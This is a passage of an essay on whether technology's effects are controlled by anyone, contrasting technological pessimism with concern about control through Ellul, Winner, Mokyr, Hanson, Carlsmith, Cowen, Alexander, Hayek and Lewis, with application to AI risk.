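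A technological pessimist believes that new technology does more harm than good. The concern about control is about how the effects of technology arise and whether anyone can correct them. A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who thinks employers buy machines to break unions is pessimistic but believes somebody is in control, while an optimist may think nobody is in control and welcome that. In notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, Garfinkel similarly separates whether AI will lead to a worse outcome from whether people will have less freedom to choose the outcome. He thinks AI could turn out much worse by today's values than farming did by the values of foragers, but he doubts that any generation under strong competitive pressure really chooses its future.

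### Ellul and Winner

In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argues that human purposes no longer guide technology at all. His subject is "technique", meaning every method that people adopt for its efficiency, including ways of running a bank or a government as well as machines. He writes that no outside rule or judgement constrains technique, and that everything else becomes technique too. People do not resist, in his account, because they now revere technique as they once revered the sacred. Workers take pride in their motorcycles and radios, and even people whom machines have ruined feel guilty about attacking them.

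If Ellul is right, no reform could restore control, because a planning ministry is a collection of efficient methods and would only add to the problem. But his theory is very hard to test because he dismisses artisans, small farmers and other exceptions as leftovers with no future. The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals looks like a rule that people imposed on technology from outside, unless the work of the scientists and inspectors who made it effective counts as another set of efficient methods.

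Treating technology as an agent can also excuse the people who use it. Winner mentions Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who partly blamed modern technology for the extent of the Nazis' crimes. He also quotes the economist Seymour Melman, who responded to talk of runaway weapons by saying that men may be captives, "but only of other men". Most scholars of technology now stress how society shapes it. Yet nearly every influential American who speaks about AI describes it as in some way out of control, according to *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* in Technology and Society.

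Winner himself takes a more moderate position. He accepts that inventors, companies and users make real choices, but thinks their choices add up to results nobody chose. He calls this technological drift, and his best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland.

In the 1960s, reindeer herders began to use snowmobiles instead of skis and dogsleds. The machines were fast enough to round up the reindeer in a single operation, so the herders no longer spent the winter close to their animals, and the tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised chases harmed pregnant females. Families now needed cash for the machines and their upkeep. Many had to sell their animals and give up herding, and a society that had been highly equal soon had clear winners and losers.

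The herders had chosen the snowmobile for good reasons, and it did what they wanted, but they had not chosen its other effects. A community this small might have agreed to limit the machines, much as Ostrom's fishers agreed to take turns at the best spots, but many of the losers may not have known they were losing until it was too late. Winner thinks this is a general weakness of democracies that rely on interest groups, because people cannot organise to defend an interest before they know it is in danger, and by then the effects may be irreversible.

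He thinks some such effects can be foreseen. Anyone could have predicted that cities would become noisier, but hardly anyone planned to prevent it. He compares modern citizens to sleepwalkers because they let technology set the terms of their lives without discussing it as they would discuss a law. He proposes that people who will live with a technology should help design it, and that it should be easy for non-experts to understand and easy to change, as Collingridge also recommended. More drastically, he suggests disconnecting some systems for a time to find out what they do for people and how much people depend on them. He admits that his proposals sound utopian. Disconnecting a hospital's computers could kill patients, so the idea suits only systems that people can safely do without for a while.

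### Three practical tests

Three questions help distinguish a technological pessimist from someone worried about control. Would better control over the technology satisfy the critic? Does the worry extend to technologies that people welcome? Would addressing it require people to stop developing the technology?

| Position | Would better steering satisfy the critic? | Does it cover welcome technologies? | Does it require stopping development? |
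|---|---|---|---|
| General pessimism | Only if it removed most of the harm | Only if they do hidden harm | Often |
| Ellul | He thought it was impossible | Yes | No, he offered no way to stop it |
| Winner | Yes, if the public took part | Yes | No, apart from his temporary experiments |
| Concern about control | Yes | Yes | Only where people could not correct the results later |

Factory farming shows how the answers can divide people who seem to agree. Suppose every country held an informed vote on it and chose to keep it. A critic who objected only that nobody had chosen the system would have no complaint left, while a critic who objected to the animals' suffering would still object. Most real critics would probably make both objections, because people mostly want control so that they can put things right.

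Gradual disempowerment is a clear example of a worry about technology that people welcome, since they would lose their influence partly because they liked what AI gave them. A pessimist who looked only for products that harm their users would miss this danger.

A technological pessimist and someone worried about control may both support a pause in development, but for different reasons. The person worried about control would have reason to drop the demand once there was a reliable way to detect and reverse the harm. A critic who always finds another reason to continue the pause is probably a pessimist.

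### Earlier fears about machines

Pessimists have worried about machines for centuries, so their earlier predictions can be checked against what happened. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) examines the fears that machines will put masses of people out of work, that they will make life less human, and that technical progress will end.

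The fear of mass unemployment was mostly wrong. In 1772 the English writer Thomas Mortimer hoped never to see machines such as sawmills, because they would replace thousands of workers. David Ricardo once thought that machinery benefited everyone, but in 1821 he said it could seriously harm the working class. Mokyr and colleagues find that such large-scale unemployment did not occur during the Industrial Revolution. Machines could do only some of what people did, and they created a need for mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products created new industries. The children of ruined handloom weavers could become telegraph operators, a job that no economist in 1800 had foreseen.

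The fear that work would become less human was better founded. Adam Smith had warned that people who spent their lives repeating a few simple operations would become stupid and ignorant. Early factories were often dangerous, and owners used fines and locked gates to discipline workers who were used to keeping their own hours. Mokyr and colleagues also accept that wages were slow to rise.

The third fear, that discovery and innovation would run out, proved badly wrong. In 1903, two years before Einstein published his special theory of relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson wrote that scientists had already discovered the most important physical laws. In the 1930s the economist Alvin Hansen feared that innovation was running out.

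Some of these anxieties seem to be reactions to change itself. In a summary for LSE Business Review, the three economists note that many old complaints are the reverse of modern ones. Nineteenth-century workers disliked having to leave home for a factory with fixed hours, while people now complain that work follows them home and that their hours are unpredictable.

This is a poor record for pessimism, but it does not show that anyone was in control. Nobody planned the weavers' ruin or the jobs that rescued their children. In 1765 William Mildmay conceded that machinery might "destroy the necessity of labour", but he recommended it anyway because other nations would otherwise outcompete Britain. His forecast was mistaken, but he described the lack of control well. Mokyr and colleagues compare his reasoning to a prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the game with ten players.

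The record is also limited evidence about AI. Mokyr and colleagues found it "frighteningly plausible" in 2015 that this time would be different, though they thought permanent mass unemployment very unlikely. They relied on comparative advantage, the principle that people can gain from trade by doing what they are relatively best at, even when someone else does everything better. The principle implies that people would still have useful tasks, but it does not determine how much they would be paid. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a response to their paper, gives much the same reason for doubt as Korinek and Stiglitz, that machines can now replace brains.

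### Hanson's charge that people fear the future

Robin Hanson thinks that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's values depend heavily on their culture, and cultures can differ enormously.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at about the same pace as technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably become more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.
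4. So people's descendants will soon have very different values, even if nobody builds advanced AI.

At fifty times the present pace, a person who lived for eighty years would see as much change as now takes 4,000.

Hanson adds that if people had understood what changes were coming, they would probably have voted against most of them. He suspects progress has depended partly on their ignorance. About fifty years ago, he says, the public could picture a nuclear-powered future unusually clearly, and rejected it. He fears AI may now be making the future vivid enough for people to reject it too.

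Nuclear power is a doubtful example, since rising costs and weak demand for electricity also held it back. Winner had made a similar point about ignorance but drew the opposite lesson. He thought Western societies had committed themselves to accepting whatever unforeseen results technology brought, called this progress, and treated any demand to know the results in advance as a kind of heresy.

Both writers may exaggerate how much progress depended on ignorance. Someone in 1780 who foresaw only the ruin of the weavers might well have voted against the power loom, but might have voted for it if they had also foreseen that far fewer children would die. People with good foresight would also have had options besides yes or no, such as accepting the mills but building the sewers first.

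In his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson concedes that people may have benefited from past change through luck, and that continued change might take civilisation somewhere nobody wants to go. He even says it may be worth considering a central power able to control change worldwide. But he argues that AI is not the fundamental problem. He expects AI systems to behave roughly like people, because companies will design them for jobs that people do now. He also expects laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain people.

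Hanson's charge generalizes the concern that nobody is in control rather than refuting it, since it treats AI as only one source of change that nobody steers. His third step also makes the concern more serious. Farming spread so slowly that people forgot any other life, but if change became fifty times faster, many people would remember the world they had lost.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson in an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the fact that companies will train AI to fit into the economy to the conclusion that it will share human values. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting people if AI systems held most of the physical power.

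But Carlsmith is more interested in what follows if Hanson is right about people. Carlsmith says that if human values, left alone, would drift until the future contained nothing that people today could value, even after careful reflection, then anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control. It would be strange to treat such drift as a reason to relax about AI.

Hanson asks whether people today aren't glad that the ancient Greeks did not force Greek values on them. Carlsmith answers that this proves little, because almost anyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values. If people created beings that wanted to maximise suffering, those beings would also be glad that nobody had interfered. He thinks it is better to ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. Perhaps Aristotle, who defended slavery, would have come to see that it was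 wrong if someone had explained why. In that case, preventing abolition would have defeated his own deeper aims. But this comforting answer holds only if reason guided the change, and Hanson denies that it mostly did.

Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what future people value, and thinks others should take that unease seriously. Garfinkel suggests in his notes that values may also be the wrong place to intervene. He thinks that in the shift to farming, technology and the economy changed and values largely followed, rather than people taking up farming because they had come to approve of slavery and hierarchy.

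### What follows from ignorance

If nobody can foresee where a technology leads, it is unclear whether people should be alarmed or reassured. Cowen (2023), an economist, recommends "radical agnosticism" in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Nobody at the start of printing really knew what it would bring, and he thinks nobody can now foresee the long-run effects of AI. He therefore considers every detailed scenario unlikely, including the ones in which everyone dies. He warns that people can talk themselves into pessimism, because it is much easier to describe how things might end than how a complicated future might work.

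Cowen also rejects the comparison with boarding a plane that may not land safely. A nervous passenger can stay on the ground, but Cowen thinks the long period of stability most Americans have known is ending whatever they do about AI, so they may as well get its benefits in return for the upheaval.

Scott Alexander replied to Cowen within days in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to reason that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what was going to happen, and they would not find that reassuring. He then tries three ways of making Cowen's argument work.

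One way to judge the danger is to rely on past experience. None of the roughly one hundred major inventions since farming has killed everyone, so the next one probably won't either. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species of human ancestor has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, and that this record makes the danger look close to certain. The two comparisons give different answers, so choosing between them requires an argument.

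Cowen might also mean that extinction is only one of a hundred possible futures. But that number depends on how people choose to divide up the future. If an alien ship were on its way, the aliens might be coming to trade, study or preach, but listing a hundred more peaceful motives would not make the ship any safer. Finally, Cowen might mean that people should ignore a danger until someone proves it. Alexander recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some doctors treated the lack of studies on person-to-person spread as a reason to relax.

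Alexander is right that ignorance is not evidence of safety. He is less convincing when he says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent chance. Someone who knew nothing about the colour of a ball would then give red, blue and green 50 per cent each, which adds up to 150 per cent. Ignorance alone does not justify any estimate, high or low. Alexander's own estimate of a 33 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction rests on arguments that readers have to judge for themselves.

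Cowen's point about stability holds despite this criticism, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. Even if great change is coming anyway, people may still be able to slow it, which would give them more time to notice mistakes.

Garfinkel explains why people can stay worried about a vague danger. Suppose a new danger seems at first to have a 10 per cent chance of being disastrous. If researchers can study it properly, nine times out of ten the estimate falls to 1 per cent, and one time in ten it rises to 91. Before the research, the right estimate is 10 per cent, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 91 = 10. Most dangers that people can study therefore end up looking small, while those they cannot study stay at 10 per cent. Over time, the most worrying dangers will tend to be the ones hardest to analyse.

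Garfinkel thinks this may be one reason why people who study threats to humanity worry so much about AI, compared with climate change. This does not make them irrational, because a clearer view might alarm them more. But a fear can survive years of discussion without being well founded. That caution fully applies to the fear that nobody will control a transformative technology, because it is particularly hard to analyse.

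Cowen accepts much of the premise behind the concern. He thinks that nobody can foresee the results of AI, and in 2023 he saw no prospect of international cooperation on it. He still expects the good effects to considerably outweigh the bad. He therefore disagrees with those who hold the concern mainly about how change tends to turn out when no one steers it.

### Hayek and order without design

Cowen advises his readers to listen to their "inner Hayekian". The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no one planned some of the best things people have, including language, money and much of the law. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he imagined that tin suddenly became scarce. The price would rise, and thousands of manufacturers would use less tin or switch to something else, although few of them would know what had happened. No planner could have directed them as well, because the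 relevant knowledge was scattered among people who each knew only their own business.

Hayek's argument shows that an outcome is not bad simply because nobody chose it. It also gives a reason to expect some unsteered outcomes to be better than anything people could design. But markets work well partly because they correct errors. A manufacturer who wastes tin loses money, and eventually stops wasting it or goes out of business. This correction fails if the person who makes the mistake does not bear the loss, or if the damage is irreversible by the time it shows. Hayek accepted part of this point in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he wrote that prices do not properly reflect the harm from factory smoke, and that competition was compatible with bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours.

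The scale of a mistake also matters. Suppose a hundred towns each adopt a different version of a technology, and each version has a 5 per cent chance of ruining its town. On average five towns are ruined, and the other 95 can learn from them. If all the towns adopt the same version, the average loss is the same, but there is a 5 per cent chance that every town is ruined and nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Unplanned experiments are much safer when they are small and separate, which they cannot be when a technology spreads everywhere at once.

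Hayek also thought that customs survive because the groups that follow them prosper. That is some evidence that old customs are useful, but a custom can help a group grow without being good for its members, as farming probably did at first.

### Lewis on the danger of steering

Anyone who wants society to control a technology must also say who would exercise that control. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the writer C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people have over others. Whoever controls aeroplanes or radio can deny them to others or use them against others. Lewis was most worried about power over people not yet born. If one generation learned to shape its descendants through selective breeding and scientific education, later generations might have better machines, but they would be weaker, because their ancestors would already have decided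 what they were like. Even in that first generation, a small number of planners would do the shaping.

Lewis did not expect this power to give the planners real control either. He thought that once they had rejected traditional morality as arbitrary, they would have only their own impulses to guide them, and those impulses would come from accidents such as heredity, digestion and the weather. A few people could then have complete power over the future and still produce one that nobody had good reason to choose. This argument assumes that people who give up traditional morality have no other reasons to act on, which many philosophers would deny, but his warning about unequal power does not depend on that assumption.

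Carlsmith has a partial answer. He imagines someone diverting a boulder from a button that would create one person to a button that will create another with different values. Whoever diverts it has not brainwashed anybody, since the first person never existed. He adds that people can try to prevent a worthless future while leaving room for moral progress that they would approve of on reflection. But somebody still has to decide which changes count as progress, and he admits that diverting the boulder can look like playing God.

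The same problem comes up in politics. Cowen thinks people worried about AI are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state to lower a risk that is far from certain, according to the description of an interview he posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). The central power that Hanson mentions would be an extreme case. It might end unsteered change, but if it governed badly, people could be stuck with a harmful outcome that somebody had chosen.

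Controlling a particular harm requires much less power than controlling the future. Governments phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer without deciding what future generations should value. Limits on AI might be harder to keep this narrow. An authority able to inspect every large data centre and shut down any developer could use the same powers to silence critics or protect favoured companies, so people would need a way to remove it without its consent.
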